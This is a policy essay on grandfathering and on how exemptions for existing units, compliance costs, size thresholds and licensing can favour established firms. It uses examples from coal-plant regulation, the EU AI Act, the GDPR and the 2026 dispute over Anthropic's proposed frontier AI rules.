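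With that correction, his reasoning fits the final text, under which one lawful sale before the deadline exempts every later copy of the same design. A vendor that expects to redesign its product soon gains little from such a sale. Vranken also predicted a race to market, but said only that some companies "might" exploit the timetable. Both men described an incentive, and neither cited a company that had acted on it.

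The law firm Hogan Lovells questioned whether the AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems gives them an unfair market advantage. It noted that product-safety laws generally set a later but fixed date after which companies can no longer sell non-compliant goods. The AI Act similarly requires all providers of general-purpose models to comply by August 2027, and the firm found no convincing reason to treat high-risk systems differently.

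The advantage could be larger for software than for machines. An exempt power plant can produce only a limited amount of electricity, so newcomers eventually find customers whom the old plants can't supply. A vendor can sell copies of an exempt hiring tool to any number of private employers. If compliance costs €1 million and a newcomer expects 100 customers, it must charge each €10,000 more to cover the cost, while the exempt vendor can undercut it for every customer in the market. To compete, the newcomer would need a better product or customers willing to pay extra for a compliant one.

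### The premises the argument needs

Delaying the replacement of old units does serious harm only if they last a long time. In the machine example, the exemption lengthens a machine's life by a fifth. If upkeep rose by 50 a year instead of 2, the original machine would last 2 years and the exempt one 2.4, so the delay would add 1.6 units of pollution instead of 8. The windfall on a machine bought just before the rule would still be 44. An exemption can therefore enrich established firms even when it barely delays replacement.

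The argument also depends on new units being cleaner or safer than old ones. If they aren't, keeping old units longer adds no pollution. Stavins expects exemptions to do the most damage where technology is improving quickly and where old units pollute more as they age.

Exemptions delay replacement much only if compliance costs enough to affect decisions. A rule that added 2 to the price of a machine, instead of 44, would keep old machines in use for only about five weeks longer. The effect also depends on how the market is regulated. Stavins suggests that electricity companies became more sensitive to compliance costs after deregulation, because they could no longer count on regulators to let them pass those costs on to customers.

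Finally, the exemption has to last. With a two-year grace period, the owner of a brand-new machine would still have to pay the 44, but later. The owner of a nine-year-old machine would get 8 of the 9 that a permanent exemption would bring, and then scrap the machine. A grace period removes most of the reason to rush to buy a new machine, but still spares owners whose machines are nearly worn out.

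Coal plants met these conditions unusually well. They last for decades, pollution controls added about a quarter to the price of a new one, and the exemption for existing plants had no end date. It is less clear that AI products meet them, because developers replace models far more often than utilities replace power plants.

Many opponents of grandfathering would accept a limited exemption. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007), Nash and Revesz aim their criticism at exemptions without significant limits, which they consider unjustified even on grounds of fairness. On the 2016 panel, Revesz agreed that old plants should not have had to meet new-plant standards immediately. He suggested that an exemption could last for the working life that owners expected when the law passed. In the machine example, it would end at 10 years and so would not cover the two extra years that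 the exemption makes profitable.

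## The case for exempting what already exists

Defenders of grandfathering argue that changing an old plant or product can cost more than the benefits are worth, and that owners who relied on the old rules deserve protection. They add that some laws could not pass without an exemption, and that limits on a shared resource require the cooperation of its existing users. These arguments support some exemptions, but rarely one as broad as the AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems.

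### When changing something old costs too much

Shavell concludes that the law should sometimes require a better smoke scrubber only in new factories. A factory that already has a scrubber would pay full price for the better one and gain only the improvement over the old one, while a factory under construction would pay the same price and get the whole benefit.

He gives the example of a firm whose existing safety device leaves a 7% chance of an accident. Whether the firm should replace the device depends on how much harm an accident turns out to cause.

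| Harm from an accident | Cost of a better device | Accident risk with it | Fall in expected harm | Best policy for this firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700,000 | $20,000 | 5% | $14,000 | Exempt it |
| $900,000 | $22,000 | 4% | $27,000 | Make it comply |

Other costs can reverse either result. If the old device costs $9,000 to maintain, replacing it costs $11,000 more than keeping it, and the first firm should comply. If fitting the better device requires $8,000 of building work, the second firm's bill rises to $30,000 and it should be exempt. But if that firm is already renovating and the building work adds only $1,000, it should comply.

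The renovation example gives the economic case for ending an exemption when an owner makes modifications, since new equipment is cheapest to install during rebuilding. Shavell criticises the US power-plant rules because, in important cases, they end an exemption only if a modification increases pollution, even though controls may also be cheap to install during other modifications.

The argument applies only to precautions that last. Inspecting a tank for leaks last year doesn't make this year's inspections cheaper, so old and new firms should inspect equally often. The argument is also weaker for a firm that took no precautions before the rule, as may be true of an AI developer facing its first regulation. Such a firm would get the full benefit of its first safety device, as a new factory would, so only the extra cost of adding the device afterwards could justify exempting it.

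The main objection is that the case for an exemption can weaken over time. Old equipment costs more to maintain as it ages, and better technology increases the benefit of replacing it. Shavell himself doubts that power plants should have an exemption without a time limit, and suggests either limiting it or requiring evidence that it is still justified. He is more comfortable with permanent exemptions for houses built too close to a road, because moving a house will always be expensive and the benefit is mostly aesthetic.

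### Whether owners have a fair claim

Imposing a new cost on existing owners who obeyed the law at the time can seem unfair, because they have already spent their money, while newcomers can take the rule into account before investing. The US Supreme Court expressed this idea in 1994 when it wrote, in a passage that Shavell quotes, that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted".

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that uncertainty about the law resembles other uncertainty that firms face. Firms lose money when customers' tastes change or a competitor invents something better, and governments don't usually compensate them. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, summarises Kaplow's two main points as being that relief weakens the incentive to anticipate desirable legal changes and that insurance markets can normally handle the risk. On this view, a good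 new rule should usually apply to everyone, and perhaps to past conduct.

Suppose an AI developer can keep full records of its training data for $1 million now or reconstruct them later for $5 million, and it sees a 50% chance that a future law will require them. If the law would cover existing models, waiting costs $2.5 million on average, so the developer keeps the records. If it expects an exemption for existing models, waiting costs nothing, so it doesn't keep them. When the law arrives, the developer can truthfully argue for an exemption because compliance would be very expensive, but it would be that expensive partly because the developer expected to be exempt.

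Shavell replies that the objection applies to taxes and to strict liability, under which firms pay for all the harm they cause. It applies less strongly to rules that prescribe particular precautions. A factory that installed the scrubber required by law had no choice that an exemption could have distorted. Few rules prescribed how frontier AI developers should train or document their early models, so they had more freedom, and Kaplow's objection applies more strongly to them than to the factory owner.

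Shavell's point about insurance gives weaker support for exemptions. In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, Shavell (2014) argues that firms mostly can't buy insurance against legal change, because one new law can cause losses for many policyholders at once. In his 2008 article, he had accepted that private insurance made this kind of relief unnecessary. He concludes in the later paper that new standards should be somewhat milder than they would otherwise be, but lawmakers could apply milder standards to old and new firms alike.

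Fairness also depends on what a company could have foreseen. A company that launched a hiring tool in 2020, before the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, has a reasonable claim to some relief. One that launches in November 2027 will get the same exemption, even though the final law will have been public for more than three years.

### Exemptions as the price of a law

The political argument is that established firms can block a law unless it spares what they already own. If so, the alternative to an exemption may be no law. In the panel discussion by Revesz and colleagues, Revesz said that exempting existing plants helps win their owners' support, or at least reduce their opposition.

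William Bumpers, the panellist who represented coal plants, said it would have been politically impossible in 1970 to make every major source of air pollution install controls. *Struggling for Context* (Oren, 2016), a response to a book by Revesz and Jack Lienke, describes one obstacle: the chairmen of the Senate and House committees responsible for the Clean Air Act both came from West Virginia, a coal state.

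Lienke objects that Congress regulated existing water polluters only two years later. The Clean Water Act of 1972 initially gave them a milder standard than it set for new sources, and a stricter one followed seven years later. He argues that Congress could have treated old power plants the same way or put an end date on their exemption. To justify a permanent exemption, its defenders would need to show that owners could have blocked these compromises too.

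Oren thinks the comparison proves little. A federal permit programme already covered existing water polluters in 1972, so Congress was continuing to regulate them. He also disputes that the 1970 exemption was simply a concession on cost. Congress adopted national standards for new plants partly to stop industry from moving to regions with cleaner air and looser rules. That reasoning didn't apply to existing plants, which Congress expected the states to control by enforcing national limits on pollution in the air.

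Lienke said some states lacked the resources or political will to enforce their plans, and that some plants built tall chimneys that sent their pollution to other states. In 2010, about 40% of Americans still lived in areas that exceeded at least one national limit, although Bumpers attributed most of this to vehicles.

Covering old plants in the statute might not have solved the problem. In 1972, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for power plants' cooling water intakes, which kill fish and other wildlife. According to Oren, the agency didn't set these standards until 2004, and states decided what to require case by case in the meantime. Owners with enough influence to win an exemption may also be able to delay or weaken the rule they would face without one.

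This history makes it plausible that Congress had to give old plants some relief, but not that the relief had to be permanent. In 1970, it was reasonable to expect many old coal plants to close, because burning oil was often cheaper and utilities were planning nuclear plants. But the coal plants stayed open after the 1973 oil embargo and the end of the nuclear expansion. An end date on the relief would have cost their owners little if the plants had closed as expected, and would have protected the public when they didn't. The delay harmed public health. Lienke said that a later rule on pollution crossing state lines was projected to prevent about 13,000 early deaths a year.

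Lawmakers writing AI rules may not need to offer as much. California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws without exempting older models from most duties, but those duties are mainly plans, reports and audits. Developers might fight harder for an exemption if a law required expensive changes to the models themselves.

### Limits on a shared resource

When several users share a resource, such as a fishery, existing users can often keep taking from it until they agree to a limit, so they have little reason to accept one that gives their shares to somebody else. *Grandfathering* (Damon, Cole and colleagues, 2019) reviews environmental uses of the practice, from long-lived systems of common property to climate negotiations. It finds that grandfathering can harm sustainability, partly because users who expect it have no reason to cut back early, but that it can also be the only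 way to get the parties to negotiate.

*Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* argues that giving fishing rights to existing users can also work better over time than auctioning them. Fishers are more willing to invest in discovering and building up stocks if they expect to keep the benefits. Recognising their rights also gives them a reason to manage the fishery together.

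These arguments support giving incumbents a capped share, but not an unlimited right to continue. Suppose ten boats each catch 100 tonnes of fish a year, but the fishery can sustain only 600 tonnes. Regulators could give each boat a right to 60 tonnes and require newcomers to buy rights from existing owners. The established boats would have an advantage, but the total catch would fall from 1,000 tonnes to 600. If regulators instead restricted only new boats, the existing ones could keep catching 1,000 tonnes, and the fishery would still decline.

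*Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) shows that, even with capped shares, the rush to qualify before the cap begins can leave the resource in worse condition than if nobody had expected regulation.

A proposed alternative, "Reverse-Grandfathering", would still hand out rights for free but reward firms for having used less. In a simulated market of nearly 5,000 large fishing firms on the high seas, it substantially increased fish stocks and overall welfare compared with ordinary grandfathering or an auction. Existing users still get something for agreeing to the cap, but they no longer gain by overfishing beforehand.

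No AI rule in force sets a cap of this kind. The closest equivalent would be an agreement to limit the total compute used for training, with each developer's share based on its past use. It might need the consent of the leading developers, and it could reduce total training compute even while favouring them. But if they expected the agreement, they would have reason to start larger training runs before it took effect.

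The shared-resource argument gives no support to the AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems, which preserves a freedom to continue and even to expand.

### What the EU's reasons can justify

In recital 177 of the AI Act, the EU's legislators justified the exemption for existing high-risk systems by citing legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and the need to avoid disrupting the market or interrupting the use of AI systems. A grace period with a fixed deadline would also give companies legal certainty and time to adapt.

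Avoiding disruption is the best argument for a longer exemption. If a vendor withdrew an old hiring tool because compliance was too expensive, employers would have to replace it. Yet public authorities need continuity as much as private employers do, and legislators still set a 2030 deadline for the systems public authorities use. The recital justifies that deadline by citing public accountability, but does not explain why systems used by private customers should never face one.

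Shavell's cost calculation also works differently for software, because a vendor can improve a design once and supply the new version to every customer. Suppose bringing an old hiring tool up to standard would cost €1 million and prevent €10,000 of harm for each employer that used it. With 50 customers, the benefit is €500,000 and an exemption makes sense, but with 200 it is €2 million and the vendor should comply. Since the Act lets an exempt vendor keep adding private customers, an exemption that was justified at the cut-off date could stop being justified without any change to the product.

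### Which duties would require retraining

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines took a more targeted approach to older general-purpose models. When the grace period for these models ends, providers don't have to retrain them or remove the influence of particular training data ("unlearning") if they can't undo what they did in the past, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering it would be disproportionately burdensome. Providers must disclose and justify these gaps in their copyright policy and their public summary of the training data.

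This fits Shavell's argument better than exempting the whole model does, because it removes only the work that is impossible or very costly to do afterwards. But Kaplow's objection still applies, because a provider that kept poor records may have to disclose less than one that kept good records, although it must explain why.

Duties about how a model was made are usually the hardest to apply after training. Developers can't simply delete one book from a trained model, because training spreads each text's influence across a huge number of parameters. Duties about what a developer does with a finished model are easier to apply, regardless of the model's age.

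The table combines the AI Act's data-quality duty for high-risk systems with several of its duties for general-purpose models. The last three duties apply only to models that pose systemic risk.

| Duty | What an older model would need | Does the cost argument support relief? |
|---|---|---|
| Use training data that meets quality standards | Better data and possibly retraining | Yes, if the original data falls short |
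| Respect copyright holders' refusals when collecting data | Retraining or unlearning to remove works already used | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | A search through old records | Only where records are missing or very costly to recover |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Test runs on the finished model | No |
| Report serious incidents | Staff and a reporting procedure | No |
| Protect the model from theft | The security used for newer models | No, unless the developer has already published the model |

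Testing, reporting and security are mostly continuing efforts, like inspecting a tank for leaks. But Shavell counts a reporting system as a lasting investment if a firm built it to satisfy earlier rules. A developer that already reports incidents under California's 15-day deadline might therefore have a case, though a weak one, for keeping its system when another state requires reports within 72 hours. This argument is available only to developers that already have a system.

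Testing an old model may be cheap, but fixing a problem the tests reveal may not be. The developer might be able to filter dangerous requests or restrict who can use the model, without retraining it. If those measures failed, it would have to retrain the model or withdraw it. Either could be expensive, but the tests would also have shown that the potential harm was greater than anyone knew, and in that case Shavell's calculation weighs against an exemption.

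## The case that compliance costs and size thresholds matter more than exemptions

Supporters of a third position consider grandfathering a side issue. They argue that a rule can protect leading companies even if it exempts nobody, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, safety staff and auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. They think exemptions matter less than where lawmakers set the size threshold and whether a newcomer that crosses it needs permission before it can sell anything.

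### How an equal rule can favour large companies

Suppose a safety programme costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for an incumbent that takes in $10 billion and 20% for a newcomer that takes in $50 million. Exempting the incumbent's existing products would save it $10 million a year but barely change the competition between the two, because the newcomer would still spend 20% of its revenue on compliance. A size threshold that spares the newcomer would remove that cost.

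This depends on the cost being fixed. Some duties, such as having staff review a share of customers' requests, cost more as a company grows. The table compares the $10 million programme with a duty that costs every company 5% of its revenue.

| Rule | Fixed cost, leader | Fixed cost, newcomer | Proportional cost, leader | Proportional cost, newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for everyone | 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
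| Exemption for everything the leader already sells | 0% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Exemption for companies with revenue of $500 million or less | 0.1% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

With the fixed cost, exempting the leader widens the gap between the companies from 19.9 to 20 percentage points. With the proportional cost, it creates a 5-point gap where there was none. So the argument is strongest for plans, reports and audits, and weaker for duties whose cost rises with use. It is also weaker if compliance would force the leader to retrain an old model. If retraining cost $1 billion, the exemption would be worth 10% of the leader's revenue.

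Measuring compliance costs against revenue can also exaggerate the burden on a well-funded start-up. For a lab with $50 million in revenue and $2 billion from investors, a year of the programme would cost 0.5% of its funding. If the lab spends $200 million on a single training run, the programme adds 5% to that cost. At the frontier, computing costs are likely to keep out more newcomers than compliance costs do.

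### What happened under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a useful test because it did not exempt existing firms. Companies that already handled personal data had two years' notice, but from 25 May 2018 they had to meet the same rules as new ones.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after enforcement began, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

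By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, except in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

The vendors' own compliance costs may explain only part of this. Websites chose which vendors to drop, and those worried about their own legal position had reason to keep well-known ones. Customers could respond to AI rules in the same way, which would help established developers even if compliance cost every developer very little.

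Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They then modeled how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, and compared the long-run market with and without the law. App use and the benefit to consumers were both about a third lower with it. They did not put a value on the privacy users gained.

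Exemptions can also help small companies. Many incumbents in an app store are tiny, and an exemption for existing apps might have kept some of the lost ones going. Developers who had not launched yet would not have benefited, and would have faced more competitors with lower costs.

Together, the studies make it plausible that a rule that applies equally to new and existing firms can reduce the number of small firms and, at least briefly, strengthen the largest. Neither compares the GDPR with a version that exempted existing firms, so they can't show whether compliance costs matter more than exemptions. The GDPR also covered very small businesses, with only limited relief for size, while frontier AI laws put their heaviest duties on a few large developers.

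### What the duties cost

Good estimates of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's general-purpose model duties cost developers are scarce, but better figures exist for the EU's high-risk rules. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, reported that the quality management system providers need would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and about €71,400 a year to maintain.

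The forecast set-up cost is 19% to 33% of annual revenue for a company with €1 million in sales, but at most 0.033% for one with €1 billion. The forecasts were based on the proposed Act, and lawmakers have since simplified some requirements for smaller firms. The forecasts also cover ordinary AI products, so they are a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

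The state laws largely avoid the fixed-cost problem for frontier developers by applying the heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue. If those duties cost $10 million a year, a company just over the threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on them, and a larger company would spend a smaller share. The newcomer in the table, with $50 million in revenue, would have only the lighter duties. A threshold like this can give small rivals a slight advantage under a rule that would otherwise have favoured the leaders.

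### Problems with drawing a line

A company may limit its growth to stay below a threshold. Suppose a developer has $490 million in revenue and keeps 20% of any additional revenue as profit. Growing to $530 million would add $8 million in profit, but if the heavier duties above the threshold cost $10 million, the company would be $2 million worse off. Crossing the threshold would increase its profit only if revenue passed $540 million.

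Many French labour rules begin when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, found an unusual number of firms just below that size, which suggests that some stay small to avoid the rules. An AI company whose revenue doubles every year has less reason to stay below a size threshold, since it would exceed it by a wide margin within months. The incentive is stronger for a company that grows slowly or has a small stake in frontier AI.

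Compute thresholds also tempt developers to stay just below them. A developer could stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid a 10^26 threshold, probably without giving up much capability. But a company trying to build the best model can't stay below the threshold for long, because its competitors will use much more compute.

A fixed compute line also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million today and the price halves every two years. After six years, the run would cost $12.5 million, which many more companies could afford. The projection Sexton cites, of 357 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2030, is consistent with this trend.

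As training gets cheaper, a law that uses only a compute threshold could eventually apply in full to companies far behind the few leaders it was written for. Requiring high revenue as well reduces this problem, because a start-up that could afford a training run above the threshold would still have little revenue.

### When a newcomer needs permission

A licence or mandatory test before release makes a newcomer wait as well as pay. If a regulator took three months to approve a lab's first frontier model, a lab spending $30 million a month would spend $90 million during the wait without earning anything from the model. An established rival may also wait three months for approval of its next model, but it can keep selling the previous one.

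An approval rule can therefore have some of the effects of grandfathering even if it tests every new model equally. The effects are greater if models released before the rule began never need approval, or if the regulator falls behind, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with hazardous-waste permits. Existing waste facilities could operate while they waited for permits, but an AI lab with nothing on the market would have no existing model to offer while it waited for approval.

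A first application is probably the hardest, because a newcomer has to learn what the regulator wants without the experienced staff and earlier test records that an established developer has. The airline licensing that Stigler described was much more restrictive than a safety test with published criteria, because regulators could refuse new carriers altogether. Such a test gives officials less room to protect existing companies, though they still have some if the criteria are vague.

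The size of the obstacle depends on whether a developer needs approval before releasing a model or can release it unless the government objects. If approval is required, a slow regulator can keep a newcomer out indefinitely. Under the other rule, a slow regulator delays nobody, but a dangerous model is more likely to get through. A test can also help a newcomer by giving customers a reason to trust an unfamiliar company.

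### What Amodei has proposed

These questions became more urgent in 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed increasingly strict rules for his own industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate those risks. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, and wrote that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed".

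In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

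A draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. A company spokesperson said it represented the framework Anthropic had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

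Under the bill, the Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A newcomer could therefore have released its model without waiting for approval.

The plan that Amodei published on 30 November would give the government more power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation based on five principles:

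- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models. The government could block releases, internal use and training.
- Frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of employees.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.
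- Rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports.

For the last principle, Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capability levels without matching safeguards than cap the compute used for research. *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), describes the blocking powers together as close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent risk. This could be a much bigger barrier than the October draft's court process.

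In *AI*, an earlier post on the same essay, Parekh (2026) writes that the November plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Amodei's June essay gives general reasons for limiting regulation: rules can reduce a technology's benefits and discourage innovation, and regulators often lack the information to make good decisions.

Anthropic's 2025 proposal *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* would exempt small developers to avoid overburdening start-ups whose models pose little risk of catastrophe. It suggested, as examples, thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. A spending test would cover a heavily funded lab with few customers, which the states' revenue test misses.

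### The dispute over capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has accused Anthropic of seeking it since October 2025, when he called the company's strategy "based on fear-mongering". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he made the same charge against the November plan.

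Part of David Sacks's case is that a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers, while richer labs could absorb the cost. He said on 30 November that this threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October, he had written that Anthropic's draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

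The arithmetic supports the concern, but that prediction overstates how many companies would be affected. If training costs rise in proportion to compute and a leading model costs $1 billion to train, a model at the threshold costs about $10 million. A $10 million compliance programme would double the model developer's costs. Even 357 models worldwide in 2030 would come from far fewer companies than make up most of Silicon Valley.

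Lawmakers could meet this objection by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test. Sacks himself wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so the two sides may not be far apart on this point, despite the talk of "capture".

They disagree more deeply about whether the government should approve models at all. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies in September that they were free to slow down on their own. He objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Liability doesn't delay a newcomer's first release, but it only weakly deters a company that could never pay for a billion-dollar accident.

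Amodei writes in his November essay that compliance with AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Both positions count against the charge of regulatory capture, since a company seeking protection would normally want one lenient federal law and immunity for obeying it. The October draft was less open to state action because it would have overridden some state AI laws, though Anthropic said the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

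Critics of monopoly power object that companies that agree to slow down together could also use the agreement to limit competition. Antitrust law normally forbids such deals between rivals. Sacks accused the companies of wanting a waiver "so you can form a cartel". From a different political direction, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A government limit on the pace of development would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would not have to negotiate it among themselves.

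Progressive critics want more government oversight and less company influence over it. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his September proposals benefit Anthropic, which Karpf describes as winning the AI race. For instance, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because they could later apply for much better-paid jobs at the companies they evaluate.

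Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real motive for a slowdown could be financial, given how much money Anthropic and OpenAI are spending. They prefer to use existing laws. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but warns against letting the two companies design it.

AI safety advocates criticised Anthropic's October draft as too weak. The journalist Shakeel Hashim judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, because Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves and made dangerous models harder to block. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Licensing evaluators would make this harder, but it could also reduce their number, so new developers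 might pay higher fees and wait longer.

The table shows what each main criticism is about.

| Criticism | Made by | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A 10^25 FLOP line would burden smaller developers | Sacks | Size threshold |
| Government approval would replace product liability | Sacks | Licensing |
| An antitrust waiver would help leaders limit competition | Sacks, Hanley and Rao | Coordination between companies |
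| Mandatory tests would copy what Anthropic already does | Karpf | Testing |
| Embedded evaluators would not stay independent | Karpf | Testing |
| Evaluators could certify themselves | Hashim, Bullock | Licensing of evaluators |
| Existing laws should come first | Wimbish and Dayen | Need for new rules |

### Would the plan favour Anthropic?

Karpf is right that a leader can gain from an equal rule if it already follows the practices the rule requires. Suppose Anthropic already spends $10 million a year on a safety programme and a rival spends nothing. A law that requires the programme adds $10 million to the rival's annual costs and nothing to Anthropic's. But Anthropic's choice to run the programme had put it at a $10 million disadvantage, which the law removes. These facts are consistent with both regulatory capture and an attempt to stop competitors from gaining by cutting corners. Amodei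 gives the second reason, warning in a passage Stanton quotes that a single company that departs from safe practices could endanger the public, however safely the others operate.

The waiting period could hurt the leader most if it applies only to models that advance the industry's frontier, because a company that is catching up would not have to wait. Parekh reports that Amodei said American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader could lose much of its advantage in using AI to improve AI during a 90-day wait. If the wait instead applies to each company's own improvements, everyone slows down and the leader may keep its place.

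Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland, whose organisation forecasts AI progress and wants a much stronger slowdown, estimates that the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if companies kept it up during a rapid acceleration. The training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. So the company is accepting some burden, but far less than the proposed law would impose.

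Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the plan. Investors may have expected the rules to protect the company, but we can't tell from one morning's trading whether they were instead relieved about safety or reacting to unrelated news.

None of the criticisms in the table is about grandfathering, although the November plan leaves room for it. The plan would require companies to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. A model already in use when the law took effect might never trigger that duty unless the law set a separate deadline for it. Testing and blocking powers could still apply to older models, and the June proposal to reverse unsafe releases suggests that Amodei wants them to. If a bill limited those powers to new releases, established developers could keep selling untested models while a newcomer waited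 for permission to sell its first.

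## Do exempted plants last longer and deter new ones?

Most of the evidence on whether exemptions keep old equipment in use comes from American coal plants. Exempt boilers probably lasted longer and ran for more hours than they would have under a uniform rule. The evidence that the exemption held back new plants and upgrades is weaker. Researchers disagree most about how the exemption affected pollution, partly because they compare it with different alternatives.

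### How New Source Review works

Congress exempted old coal plants in two stages. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, large boilers whose construction began after 1971 could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Owners could often meet that limit by burning low-sulphur coal.

The 1977 amendments created New Source Review (NSR), under which large new boilers also had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise release. In practice, each one needed a scrubber, whatever coal it burned. Power-plant boilers were exempt from this requirement if construction had begun before 18 September 1978. The oldest plants faced the lightest rules. Potts notes in *Trading Grandfathered Air* that federal rules did not cover most of the emissions from unmodified plants built before 1971.

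The main expense was the scrubber, which cost between $25 million and $150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler, according to official estimates cited in *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). The owner of a new plant also needs a permit before starting construction, and permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014. In areas that fail national air-quality standards, the owner must generally offset the new plant's emissions with cuts elsewhere.

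An exempt plant becomes subject to NSR after a major modification, but not after routine maintenance. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) traces how owners and regulators have argued over this distinction almost since the programme began. In 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that a Wisconsin utility's plan to overhaul several coal units was a major modification, and a court upheld the ruling two years later.

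In 1999, the government sued seven utilities and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, over plant work done up to 20 years earlier. It demanded that the plants install the controls required of new plants or close immediately, and it sought fines of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The companies replied that replacing steam tubes and turbine blades was ordinary maintenance. In 2003, the EPA issued a rule that would have treated work as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in a year. The rule would have nearly eliminated the modification trigger, but a federal court struck it down in 2006.

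Until the late 1990s, regulators rarely enforced the trigger, so most owners had a nearly permanent exemption. The lawsuits changed that. Between 1999 and 2015, investigations led to settlements that ended the exemptions of 275 boilers, according to research that Bialek and colleagues cite.

### How long exempt boilers lasted

More than 40% of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still running in 2018, well past the 30 years lawmakers expected. The exemption may have kept them running, or boilers may last longer than lawmakers assumed. Bialek and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing exempt boilers with ones that had to comply.

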